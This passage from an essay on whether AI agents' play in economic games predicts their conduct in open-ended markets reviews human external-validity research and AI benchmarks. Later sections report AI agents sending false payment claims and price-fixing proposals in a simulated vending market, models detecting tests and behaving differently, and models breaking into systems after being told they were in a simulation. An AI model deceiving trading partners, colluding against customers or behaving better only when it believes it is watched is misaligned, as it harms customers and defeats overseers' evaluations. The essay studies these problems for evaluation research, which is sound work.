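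Camerer also argued that many experiments don't have to predict anything outside the laboratory. An experiment that informs a policy should, because the policy will apply in a particular setting. But he thought that if an experiment looks for general principles, it doesn't matter whether its results carry over to the field. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree, since a general principle of behaviour ought to hold wherever conditions are similar. A tester who uses a small game to decide whether an agent can run vending machines has a particular setting in mind, so even by Camerer's standard the results need to carry over to it.

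Kessler and Vesterlund think that much of the dispute comes from confusing the direction of an effect with its size. Let Y be some behaviour that depends on many causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

An experimenter changes X₁, one cause of an outcome Y, and keeps the other causes fixed. The size of the effect will be the same elsewhere only if it does not depend on the other causes or on the starting level of X₁. For the direction to be the same, Y only has to move one way as X₁ rises, whatever the levels of the other causes.

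The second requirement is much easier to meet. In the £10 example, suppose replacing the recipient with a charity raises k by half. The gift then rises from £3 to £3.67 in the laboratory and from £1 to £2.33 when nobody is watching. An experimenter would correctly conclude that people give more to a charity, but the increase measured in the laboratory would be half the increase when nobody is watching.

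In auctions for goods of uncertain value, such as oil fields, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the value most, and so pays too much. In experiments with students, sellers earned more when there were more bidders. Kessler and Vesterlund expect oil executives to overpay by a different amount than students, but they expect extra bidders to raise the seller's revenue with either group.

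Levitt and List had written much the same about direction and size, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013), a response to Camerer, restates that laboratory experiments are good at showing the direction of an effect but poor at measuring its exact size. List has continued to defend laboratory work, most recently in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026).

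Al-Ubaydli and List describe selection more precisely. Random assignment makes the people who receive a treatment comparable to those who don't, but only among people who agreed to take part. Suppose half of a population would volunteer for an experiment, and some message makes volunteers give £2 more but has no effect on anyone else. The experiment will correctly find a £2 effect among volunteers, but the average effect across the whole population is £1. Al-Ubaydli and List prefer what they call natural field experiments, in which people go about their usual business and don't know that a researcher has assigned them to a group. They think economists need many more of these before drawing strong conclusions about how well laboratory results carry over.

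The agreement about direction concerns what happens when an experimenter changes something, which limits its use to someone testing agents. It gives some reason to expect that contracts, which raised cooperation so much in CoopEval, would also raise it in a richer market. But a tester choosing between two agents needs to know whether the one that cooperates more in the game will also cooperate more at work. Everyone in an experiment could give more to a charity than to a stranger, both inside and outside the laboratory, even if the most generous people in the laboratory were not the most generous outside it. To find out whether they are, researchers have to follow the same people in both settings.

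### Following the same people out of the door

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested this with 363 people, mostly current and former students of the University of London. They each came to a laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played each of seven games once: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public goods game.

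The third day's task was about consumer products and was unrelated to generosity. At the end, the researchers paid everyone £30 in the same mixture of notes and coins, so that everyone would have change, and let people leave about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant approached each person with one of five requests.

| Request | People who faced it | Agreed or gave something |
|---|---|---|
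| Help carry two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight decisions from the games with responses to the five requests, and with a sixth measure that pooled the three requests for money, for a total of 48 correlations. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation of 0.54 between money sent in the trust game and gifts to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 independent comparisons, and the researchers think this one was probably a coincidence.

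Decisions in the games predicted people's reports of their own past behavior slightly better. Three of the eight decisions correlated significantly with the total score for good deeds, but no correlation was above 0.2, so no single decision accounted for more than 4% of the variation in those scores.

Most decisions in the games correlated with one another, in some cases above 0.4. Such correlations may come from the shared method rather than a stable trait, as Campbell and Fiske warned.

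The 47 failures out of 48 are weaker evidence than they may sound, because each correlation comes from few people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Some roles were played by only half the participants, and with 25 people the threshold is about 0.40. Carrying the boxes was also a poor test because only six people refused, which left little variation for a game to predict.

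A single choice is also a noisy measure of a person's character. Suppose people's choices vary so much from day to day that repeating either the game or the request outside it would give results that correlate at only 0.5 with the first results. A true correlation of 0.60 between generosity in games and generosity outside them would then appear as 0.30. Each person received only one request, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who carried boxes were more likely to give to charity. If they weren't, the games' failure to predict both would be weak evidence against them.

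The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), added a review and meta-analysis of earlier research. The average correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside it was 0.14, which means the two shared about 2% of their variation (0.14 squared). Of the reported correlations, 39.7% were statistically significant. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez suspect that researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to print, a correlation than the lack of one, so the true average may well be lower, though it is probably not zero. A study would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, and far fewer people faced each of the five requests.

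### Which part of life should a game predict?

If the games fail to predict whether people carry boxes, a defender can always say that they were never meant to, and a researcher who does find a correlation can usually think of a reason for it afterwards. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez note that others have linked behaviour in these games to shrimp fishing, beer drinking and registering books in a library.

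Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to settle in advance what the games should predict. They read 52 papers from leading economics journals that used the four games without any field data, and found that 34 named at least one setting outside the laboratory that the games should relate to. Among those 34 papers, 32% named social and household life, 26% political and social issues, 24% the design of pay and penalties, 21% charity and 18% labour relations. Some papers made much more specific connections, such as between the trust game and tattoos and piercings, or between the ultimatum game and sibling rivalry.

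They then used a language model to extend the search to more journals and surveyed experimental economists by email. All three methods pointed to similar settings. These results show what economists expect, but the study did not test whether those expectations are correct.

Charity was among the most common suggestions for the dictator game, so it was fair to expect the game to predict donations, but it didn't. None of the papers on the trust game mentioned charity, though there were only eight. This is another reason to think the one significant correlation, between the trust game and gifts to the children's charity, was due to chance.

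Camerer's claim about experiments that resemble a particular setting has also been tested directly. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) changed the dictator game step by step until it closely resembled a request for a donation. A few days after playing, participants left another session with €15 in their pockets and crossed a square where an assistant was collecting for charity.

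| Version of the game | Correlation with the donation in the square |
|---|---|
| Split €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Split it with a charity instead | about 0.18 |
| Earn the money first, by typing | about 0.58 |
| Also give it in person, to an assistant with a bucket | 0.65 |

Having people earn the money brought the greatest improvement. When the experimenters had simply given them the money, those who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 out of €5. About 100 people played each version, with different people in the last two, and the difference between 0.58 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

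A correlation of 0.65 is remarkably high for two separate acts by the same person. But in the last version of the game, an assistant stood by the door and made almost the same request, in the same words, as the assistant in the square. When the researchers later sent an email about volunteering, the more realistic games predicted who would take an interest no better than the others did. Camerer was therefore right that a laboratory game can predict behavior in a setting it closely resembles, but the researchers achieved this accuracy for only one setting, and they did so by making the game less general.

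### Skill on the pitch and in the laboratory

Generosity may depend on the situation more than skill does. If so, games that test competence should predict behavior outside the laboratory better than games that test character. Some of the best evidence on this comes from professional soccer players.

A penalty kick is close to a matching pennies game. The kicker chooses a side and the goalkeeper dives to one at almost the same moment. Suppose that a kicker scores 60% of the time when the keeper correctly dives left, 70% when the keeper correctly dives right, and 90% when the keeper goes the wrong way. (Left and right are the same for both players here.) In equilibrium, each player chooses left 40% of the time. A kick to the left then scores

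0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 = 78%

of the time, and a kick to the right scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%. If one side did better, the kicker should use it more often.

Economists often call such play minimax, because in a two-player zero-sum game it minimizes the opponent's best possible result. It implies that a player should do equally well with every action, and that earlier choices should not help anyone guess the next one. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found both patterns in penalty kicks from real matches.

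Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia docet*, then brought professional players into a laboratory. The professionals played an abstract game with the same mathematical structure as a penalty kick and came very close to equilibrium on both counts, while college students were far from it. The professionals also did better than the students at a game with four actions for each player, which none of them had seen before. These results seemed to show that people can carry a skill from their work to an unfamiliar game, and that a good player will pass an abstract test.

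In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) re-examined the data and found that the professionals were further from equilibrium than they had appeared. Those who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. In the penalty example, a kicker could go left 50% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. This would average out to the equilibrium rate of 40%, but a keeper who noticed the pattern could dive left throughout the first half and right throughout the second. The kicker would then score 75% of the time in the first half and 76% in the second, instead of 78%.

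In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010), Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tried the experiment with other people: college students, bridge professionals, world-class poker players and American professional soccer players. None of the four groups played close to minimax. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals could not transfer their skill at randomising to an unfamiliar setting.

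The two experiments are hard to reconcile, since both included professional soccer players. A broader comparison suggests that the first result is unusual. Kessler and Vesterlund cite Guillaume Fréchette's review of 13 studies that gave professionals and students the same standard games. The professionals followed the predictions of economic theory more closely than the students in only one of those studies.

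### A failed game can be a false alarm

In the staged strategy, Plott's argument that whatever fails in a simple case can't be trusted in a complex one seemed to apply to agents if the complex task demanded at least as much of some ability as the simple game did. Poker at the highest level surely demands more unpredictability than a simple laboratory game, since a player who always bluffed in the same spots would soon lose money to opponents who noticed. If top poker players still fail the laboratory game, meeting that condition is not enough for the argument to hold, because they may have the ability but not recognise that the game calls for it.

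The players' careers are only indirect evidence that they randomise well at the table, since they may win mainly by reading opponents or calculating odds. If so, a tester could wrongly assume that a complex task requires a particular ability when players can succeed without it.

False alarms make up a larger share of failures when most of the candidates are good. In an invented example, 80 out of 100 agents could do a job well, but 30% of those 80 fail a coin game, as do 90% of the other 20. That makes 24 capable agents and 18 incapable ones that fail, so more than half of the failures are false alarms. A tester using the weak form of the staged strategy would only have spent some time looking for a weakness that didn't matter, but one using the strong form would set aside 24 capable agents and might never discover the mistake.

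If an agent fails the abstract game, a tester can reduce this risk by presenting the same payoffs in a familiar form, such as a shop choosing which of two products to discount while a rival tries to guess the choice. If the agent then plays well, it probably has the skill but didn't recognise that the abstract game required it. Failing both versions would be more worrying. Wang and Navarro-Martinez's results suggest that a few details from the intended setting can make a large difference, although they studied generosity, not skill.

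### Where AI agents differ from people

The evidence on people supports some of the same worries about agents. Language models are also sensitive to context, sometimes even to the layout of a prompt, and moving from a payoff table to a real business changes much more than the layout. Models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than usual, as people do when a researcher is watching. A developer can partly avoid this problem by using the approach Al-Ubaydli and List recommend and comparing versions of an agent in ordinary use, where nothing signals a test.

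Some of Levitt and List's other factors apply less well to AI agents. Agents don't volunteer for experiments, so there are no differences between volunteers and non-volunteers, though a tester can still pick a different version of the model from the one customers will use. Agents also don't spend their winnings. Raising the prize from $1 to $1,000 changes what a person stands to gain, but for an agent it may change only a number in the prompt. The model may respond to that number because people in its training data do, which is a different reason from the one in Levitt and List's formula.

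Agents are in some ways easier to study than people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez could observe each person's response to one request only once. A tester can give an agent the same request a hundred times, without the agent remembering earlier attempts, and so remove most of the noise that may have hidden a correlation in people. The same agent can also play every version of a game, from a bare payoff table to a close copy of its future job, whereas Wang and Navarro-Martinez needed three separate groups for their four versions.

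The number of agents is a much bigger obstacle. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 takes about 400 people, and there are nowhere near 400 unrelated language models. Many are versions of one another, trained by the same few companies on similar text, so 20 models from four families may provide little more information than four models. Repeating the test can't make up for this, because it measures each model more accurately but doesn't add new ones.

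Soccer players and language models also learn in different ways. A professional can become good at penalties through practice without ever reading about minimax, and may then do badly in a laboratory game that tests the same skill in an unfamiliar form. A language model is more likely to have read the theory many times without practicing it, so it may do well in a famous game but fail to apply the same idea in a real task. A test is probably more likely to underestimate a model's ability when the game looks nothing like anything in the training data, and to overestimate it when the game is a textbook example such as the prisoner's dilemma.

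## Does an AI agent's play in games predict its conduct in richer settings?

The obvious test is to measure the same models in games and in a richer setting, then calculate the correlation, as researchers have done with people. No published study appears to have done this with solved games and an open-ended environment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' attitudes to risk from their choices between simple portfolios, but leaves open whether those attitudes persist in other economic environments.

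The closest evidence that skill in games carries over to richer settings comes from GENSTRAT, where model rankings on betting games closely matched those on its other games. That is encouraging for supporters of fixture games, but none of those games was much like running a business for a year.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested the same two models in an auction and a negotiation, with 30 trials per condition. The best strategy in the auction was to bid one's true value. One model did so in every trial and the other in only one, though its bids were usually close. In free-form negotiation, the two models reached a deal at similar rates, about 97% and 93% of trials. The large difference in how often they bid exactly their true value therefore did not carry over to how often they reached a deal. Two models are too few for a meaningful correlation between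 auction play and negotiation.

### The same game with and without a story

The best comparison so far keeps the game the same and changes only its description. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve several parties with conflicting or interdependent choices, matched them to six simple two-player games, and wrote a story for each match. The current version has 1,535 stories, and an earlier one had 2,009.

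In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Both states would be better off with limits than in an arms race, but each would gain most by building the weapons alone. The model reads the story from each side separately and recommends an action, so in effect it plays against a copy of itself. Cobben and colleagues also ran the games without a story, giving only the payoffs and two options labelled A and B.

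| Model | Both sides cooperate, stories | Both sides cooperate, bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

At least 11 of the 14 models that played both the bare-payoff and story versions almost never reached mutual cooperation with bare payoffs. A tester who had seen only those results would have had no reason to expect Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast to differ, but they were at opposite extremes in the stories. A test on which almost every model scores zero can't predict how the models will differ elsewhere.

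Concern for people who aren't players is a more likely reason for models' cooperation in stories than confusion about the game. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to find the equilibrium, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both succeeded about 87% of the time. A payoff table for two ministers leaves out the civilians whom a drone might kill by mistake, and a model that considers them has a reason to cooperate that is missing from the bare game. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories also made models less cooperative. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which two players crash unless at least one gives way, the share of games with the best joint result fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

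Results with bare payoffs predicted results in the other version better in some games than in others. Cobben and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two versions, but their figures for 13 of the models give a correlation of about 0.68 in Chicken and about 0.14 in the stag hunt, where both players do best by taking a risk together but each has a safe alternative. Both estimates are very rough. The true figure for Chicken could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and much of that correlation comes from two Qwen3 models that did badly in both versions.

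The effects of rules didn't carry over well either. In CoopEval, contracts raised cooperation the most, followed by mediation. In the stories, a mediator increased the share of games with the best joint result by 31 percentage points, while contracts increased it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. However, the two studies used different kinds of contract. In CoopEval, the players agreed on payments that changed the payoffs, whereas Cobben and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt about a binding agreement.

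The stories are still very different from an open-ended environment. Each requires one choice between two options, and the model advises someone else rather than acting itself. Even the small change from the game to these stories made a large difference, which is a bad sign for the prisoner's dilemma as a test of character.

### Harder tasks and transferable skills

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in environments further removed from a payoff table but still with a known best answer. The agents had 100 periods to buy equipment within a budget, assign workers to tasks, or set prices while demand changed in a regular pattern. They weren't given the formulas behind these environments and had to learn by trial and error.

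The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o at three levels of difficulty. All three showed substantial competence at the basic level. At the two higher levels, none came close to the maximum score, and some came close to the minimum. Newer models would certainly do better, but these results are a reason not to infer too much from success on a simple test. The higher levels pose the same kind of problem on a larger scale, and the models' competence at the basic level still didn't carry over.

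Fish and colleagues also measured tendencies that have no correct answer. They estimated each model's patience from choices between money now and money later, and its collusiveness from a market in which several agents set prices. The more patient models tended to collude more. Game theory predicts this, because a threat of future punishment deters a patient player more than an impatient one. Supporters of fixture games need results like this, in which a simple measurement predicts behaviour in a richer setting. But the comparison covered only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three models agree perfectly one time in six. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin.

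A general knowledge test wouldn't have been a good substitute for the economic tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.7% and 85.9% on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, yet they differed clearly on most of those tasks.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) reports that training a model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, or on Tetris improved its results in other games, in a block-stacking task and in a simulated online shop. This is better evidence that the tasks share a skill than a correlation between scores would be, because differences in model size can't explain it. But Sokoban and Tetris are puzzles without opponents, and the experiment doesn't show that the Tetris score of a model without this training predicts how well it will shop.

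The same project found two ways game scores can mislead. Models did no better than random play in 40% of runs without software that helped them read the screen and remember earlier moves, but beat random play in 86.7% of runs with it. In a courtroom game called Ace Attorney, models did better if their answers resembled transcripts that fans had posted online. This link disappeared once the researchers disguised the names and reworded the text. A high score might therefore reflect memorized text and predict little about a new task.

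Even two versions of the same test may not rank agents very similarly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses an industrial maintenance competition in which 149 teams entered AI agents. The organisers ranked entries on a public test and then on a hidden one. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, though the true value could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. The paper also cites correlations of 0.32–0.85 between rankings on six agent benchmarks. It would be unreasonable to expect results in matching pennies to predict success in business more accurately than results on one maintenance test predict results on another.

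### A year in a simulated market

The most detailed evidence on conduct in an open-ended environment comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where typically four agents run competing vending businesses for a simulated year. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs with 13 models in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. The agents were instructed to run the business profitably, and the instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged deception.

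A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, a threat, manipulation or a proposal to collude. Classifiers based on a Google model and an OpenAI model marked 11.5% and 10.4%. Every run contained some of these emails.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained claims that the simulator's records contradicted, including 137 false claims about payments. The agents could have checked all of these payment claims in their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. A one-shot matrix game can't reveal this fault, because it has no earlier payments to misreport.

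It is less clear how many of the falsehoods were deliberate. Summaries of the agent's reasoning were available for 218 misaligned emails, but only 33 of these summaries explicitly confirmed bad intent, mostly in cases of collusion. Many of the other emails may have been careless mistakes, although a summary can omit an intention. Seventy false claims concerned past transfers of goods, which the agents had no tool to look up. Zhu and Chang point out that a simulated market partly creates the behaviour that researchers then attribute to the agent.

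The emails also depended on what had happened earlier in the run. If an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor, the odds that its next email to that competitor would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. Low stock was associated with odds 1.58 times as high, though this result was weaker with the other two classifiers. A repeated game with messages might well have revealed the retaliation, but it would have revealed the link with low stock only if its designer had included stock in the game.

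The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, or about three-quarters over the year. The researchers had expected misconduct to increase, and the fall also runs against the pattern in repeated games, where people defect more as a known last round approaches. The agents may have tested their competitors early and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies among the worst-behaved agents can't fully explain the fall, since it also occurred within individual businesses.

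How much models earned when they ran a business alone also did not predict how often they sent misaligned emails, so a test of competence, even in the same line of business, could not replace a test of conduct. Results for an older version of a model may not help much either. Individual models' rates of misaligned email ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and they varied more than four times as much between versions from one developer as between the averages for different developers.

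An agent's conduct also depends on its partner. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, and trade for 90 simulated days. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that made a proposal and the agent that received it, which a single score for each agent doesn't capture.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games. In the Arena, open proposals to fix prices made up a larger share of its misaligned emails than of most other models'. In one email, it invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items, to "keep margins healthy for everyone". An agent that readily cooperates with the other player in a game may also cooperate with a competitor at the expense of customers. If so, the games did predict something about Opus's conduct, but it would have been a mistake to take its high score as a sign of good character.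 The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one model, which faced quite different opponents in the two studies.

### Do agents recognise the test?

A game may also fail to predict an agent's conduct because the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. These results don't show that models consider whether something is a test without being asked, or that they act on what they conclude.

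Models' written reasoning gives some idea of how often they wonder, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) covers dangerous tasks. Some require only a single answer, and in others the model controls a simulated robot step by step. Where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the robot episodes. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and there were none in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2.

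Cobben and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.34% of 2,666 samples of reasoning, but they counted only cases where a model both recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. Any such figure is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and developers often release only part of a model's reasoning (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

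Models often behave more safely when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the more obvious tests may also have been easier to pass. Experiments that change a model's reasoning give stronger evidence of cause. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. What a model has learned about tests in training may also make it safer even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test, according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

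Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models told they were in a simulation had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and broken into outside companies' systems. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

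Nobody seems to have tested whether famous games are easier to recognise as tests than realistic tasks are. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't appear to include any famous games. Suspicion was less common in *SayDo*'s robot episodes than in its single-answer episodes. This may be because longer interactions look less like tests, but the two kinds of episode also differ in other ways. In Cobben and colleagues' study, seven of the nine cases of recognition came from prisoner's dilemma stories, which made up less than a fifth of the sample, but nine cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

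A model can recognise a famous game without apparently recognising a test. GPT-5.1 could name the type of game in 96.5% of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, but fewer than 1% of its reasoning samples showed signs of recognising a test.

Realistic tasks don't reliably keep a model from recognizing a test either. *EvalDetectBench* includes transcripts from two tests based on professional work, one in programming and one covering a range of occupations. GPT-5.4 nearly always identified these transcripts as tests when asked about their origin. But when asked whether the likely motive was to get something done or to measure performance, it nearly always took them for real work.

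If an agent behaves well in both games and simulations because it suspects that both are tests, its scores may agree closely even though neither predicts what it does for a customer. A study of games and simulations could therefore look more successful than it is.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need about 30 models from as many developers as possible. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The true correlation would probably be between 0.45 and 0.85 if the study observed 0.7, and between −0.17 and 0.52 if it observed 0.2. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because models from the same developer are related.

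Researchers could partly make up for the shortage of unrelated models by training copies of one open model to cooperate more or less in games, then testing whether the copies also behave differently in a market. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* has already shown that researchers can use training to shift the preferences that such tests measure.

The games should test skill and character separately. The researchers could test skill with second-price auctions, newly generated betting games, and matching pennies against both a fair coin and a predictable program. They could test character with social dilemmas whose prompts don't tell the agent to maximise its points. Affonso's collection includes prisoner's dilemmas in which a lone defector earns 5, 6 or 7 points while the other payoffs stay the same, so the researchers could see whether the agent cooperates less as the reward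 for defecting grows. They would need to present each game in several layouts and with several stories.

Researchers could measure business results by profits in Shi and colleagues' AutoVend and in *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop with data on 98,843 real products. The eight models tested in *MerchantBench* fell well short of the human baseline, so there is still room for models to differ. *MerchantBench* also runs agents in two software frameworks, which would help show whether a result depends on the framework. Researchers could measure conduct by counting false claims and price-fixing proposals in Vending-Bench Arena. Every model should face the same set of competitors, since conduct depends partly on the other agents.

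Each model would need many runs, because luck can hide a correlation, as it may have done in the research on people. If game scores correlated at 0.9 from one set of runs to the next but profits at only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.70 would appear as

0.70 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

and a careless reader might conclude that games predict profits rather poorly.

The researchers should also compare the games with predictors that are easier to obtain or more obvious, such as a general capability score and the agent's performance in the first 30 days of the business simulation. If those 30 days predict the rest of the year much better than the games do, the games may still help diagnose failures, but they aren't needed for choosing between agents.

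Both sides should commit to numbers before anyone runs the study. Neither has published any, but their arguments suggest roughly these:

| Correlation | Supporters | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in games and profit | 0.6 or more | 0.3 or less |
| The same, among models of similar general ability | 0.3 or more | About 0 |
| Cooperation in games and honest dealing in the market | 0.4 or more | 0.14 or less, the average found in people |

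The GENSTRAT results make supporters seem more likely to be right about skill, but the stories changed play in the prisoner's dilemma so completely that critics seem more likely to be right about character. The middle row would be the hardest to settle. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from zero takes about 85 models, so the evidence there would have to come mainly from the specially trained copies.

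The researchers should also test predictions about particular failures. For example, they could test whether an agent that can't exploit a predictable player in the coin game will also miss a competitor's regular Friday price cuts. If agents that pass the coin game miss the price cuts as often as agents that fail it, the game isn't measuring the ability needed in the market, even if overall performance in the two settings is correlated.

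Finally, some of the outcomes should come from ordinary use. A company could let several of the models handle real, low-value orders, have a person check each order, and compare the rate of false statements with the rate in the simulation.

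## Should games be a gate, or one test among several?

Until someone measures how well games predict conduct in open-ended environments, testers have to choose an order of testing without that evidence. The usefulness of games isn't enough to justify requiring agents to pass them before open-ended tests, since games can be useful without a pass mark. A tester can score a matrix game exactly and replay it with one change, either before or after the vending simulation. The main benefit of running games first is that a small game can expose a broken harness before it spoils an expensive run.

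### Four designs that complement one another

The best case for treating games as one test among several comes from economics. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000, while field experiments have become much more common. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026), a longtime champion of field experiments, argues against some economists' view that the laboratory is obsolete. He compares four designs, which differ in who takes part, in what setting, and whether the participants know about the study.

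| Design | Who takes part | Setting | Do they know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Artefactual field | People from the market of interest | Built by the experimenter | Yes |
| Framed field | People from that market | Their usual task, with real goods and stakes | Yes |
| Natural field | People from that market | Their usual task, with real goods and stakes | No |

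In the AI counterpart of a laboratory experiment, researchers give a bare payoff table to whichever model is convenient. In an artefactual experiment, they give the same game to the agent that will do the job, with its own prompt, tools and harness. In a framed experiment, that agent runs a real shop, and researchers tell it in the prompt that this is a trial. In a natural experiment, a company randomly divides its ordinary orders between two versions of the agent, with nothing in either prompt to suggest a test. List classifies the comparisons that companies such as Amazon and Uber run on their customers as natural field experiments.

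By this classification, even a rich vending simulation is a built setting, so a tester who moves from matching pennies to AutoVend is still not testing in the field.

List writes the gap between a laboratory result and the effect in the actual market as a sum:

laboratory effect − market effect = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

The four terms are the errors from studying different people (S), using an artificial environment (E), making people aware of the study (A) and relying on those who agree to participate (P). An artefactual experiment removes the first error, a framed experiment removes the first two, and a natural experiment removes all four.

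In an invented example, an offer to match donations raises the average gift by £2.00 among students in a laboratory and £1.60 among regular donors in the same laboratory. The increase is £1.10 when regular donors answer a real appeal that they know is part of a study, and £0.80 when they don't know. Of the £1.20 gap, £0.40 comes from the people, £0.50 from the setting, and £0.30 from awareness and volunteering. No single experiment could have separated these effects. Similarly, if an agent keeps its promises in a payoff table but breaks them in a live shop, the two designs in between can help show where the change began.

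List also argues that each design has strengths where another is weak. A laboratory can keep participants apart, but in a natural experiment they may affect one another. If two versions of an agent sell in the same city and one cuts its prices, it may take customers from the other, which would make the cut look more beneficial than it is. But people in a laboratory may misread the situation. Professional bidders who avoided overpaying in a familiar type of auction overpaid in an unfamiliar one.

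His account of research on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it, is particularly hard to reconcile with a fixed order of testing, because researchers moved back and forth between the field and the laboratory as new questions came up. Surveys in the field suggested the effect, theorists explained it, and laboratory experiments supported the theory. Field experiments then showed that the effect depended on market experience, and researchers returned to the laboratory to study why, using brain scans.

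The analogy with AI is imperfect in several ways. List's formula concerns the effect of a change, such as a matching offer, but a tester often wants to compare agents. Agents don't volunteer, so the fourth error has no real counterpart. A company can remove every mention of a test from the prompt, but it can't be sure that the agent doesn't suspect one. A natural experiment on agents also involves customers who haven't agreed to take part, so the ethical question concerns those customers rather than the agents being tested.

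Rewards are a less obvious difference. List treats surveys separately because respondents don't receive the payoffs they choose between, and he notes that the resulting bias is largest for generous acts. Similarly, an agent can't spend the points it earns in a game. If the comparison holds, the agent's stated generosity should be particularly hard to trust, but its ability to find a best response should be less affected.

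List shows that the four designs measure different things, but a company may not need them all. If it only wants to know which of two agents earns more in its own shops, a natural experiment measures this directly. The result applies to those customers at that time, though, so the company may need a more controlled test to predict what will happen in another city or after a rule change. It may also be unwilling to let an untested agent deal with real customers, which is a good reason to run other tests first.

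### Ordering tests by the harm they can do

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends four stages: simplified scenarios, realistic tests in an isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If a new result conflicts with earlier ones, testers should investigate before moving on. The stages are meant to find failures while their consequences are contained and reversible.

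This is a strong argument for a gate between the sandbox and the pilot, but a weak one for a gate between a game and the sandbox. If the sandbox is properly isolated, an agent that trades with simulated customers can't cheat a real one. Its performance in matching pennies doesn't affect whether the isolation works.

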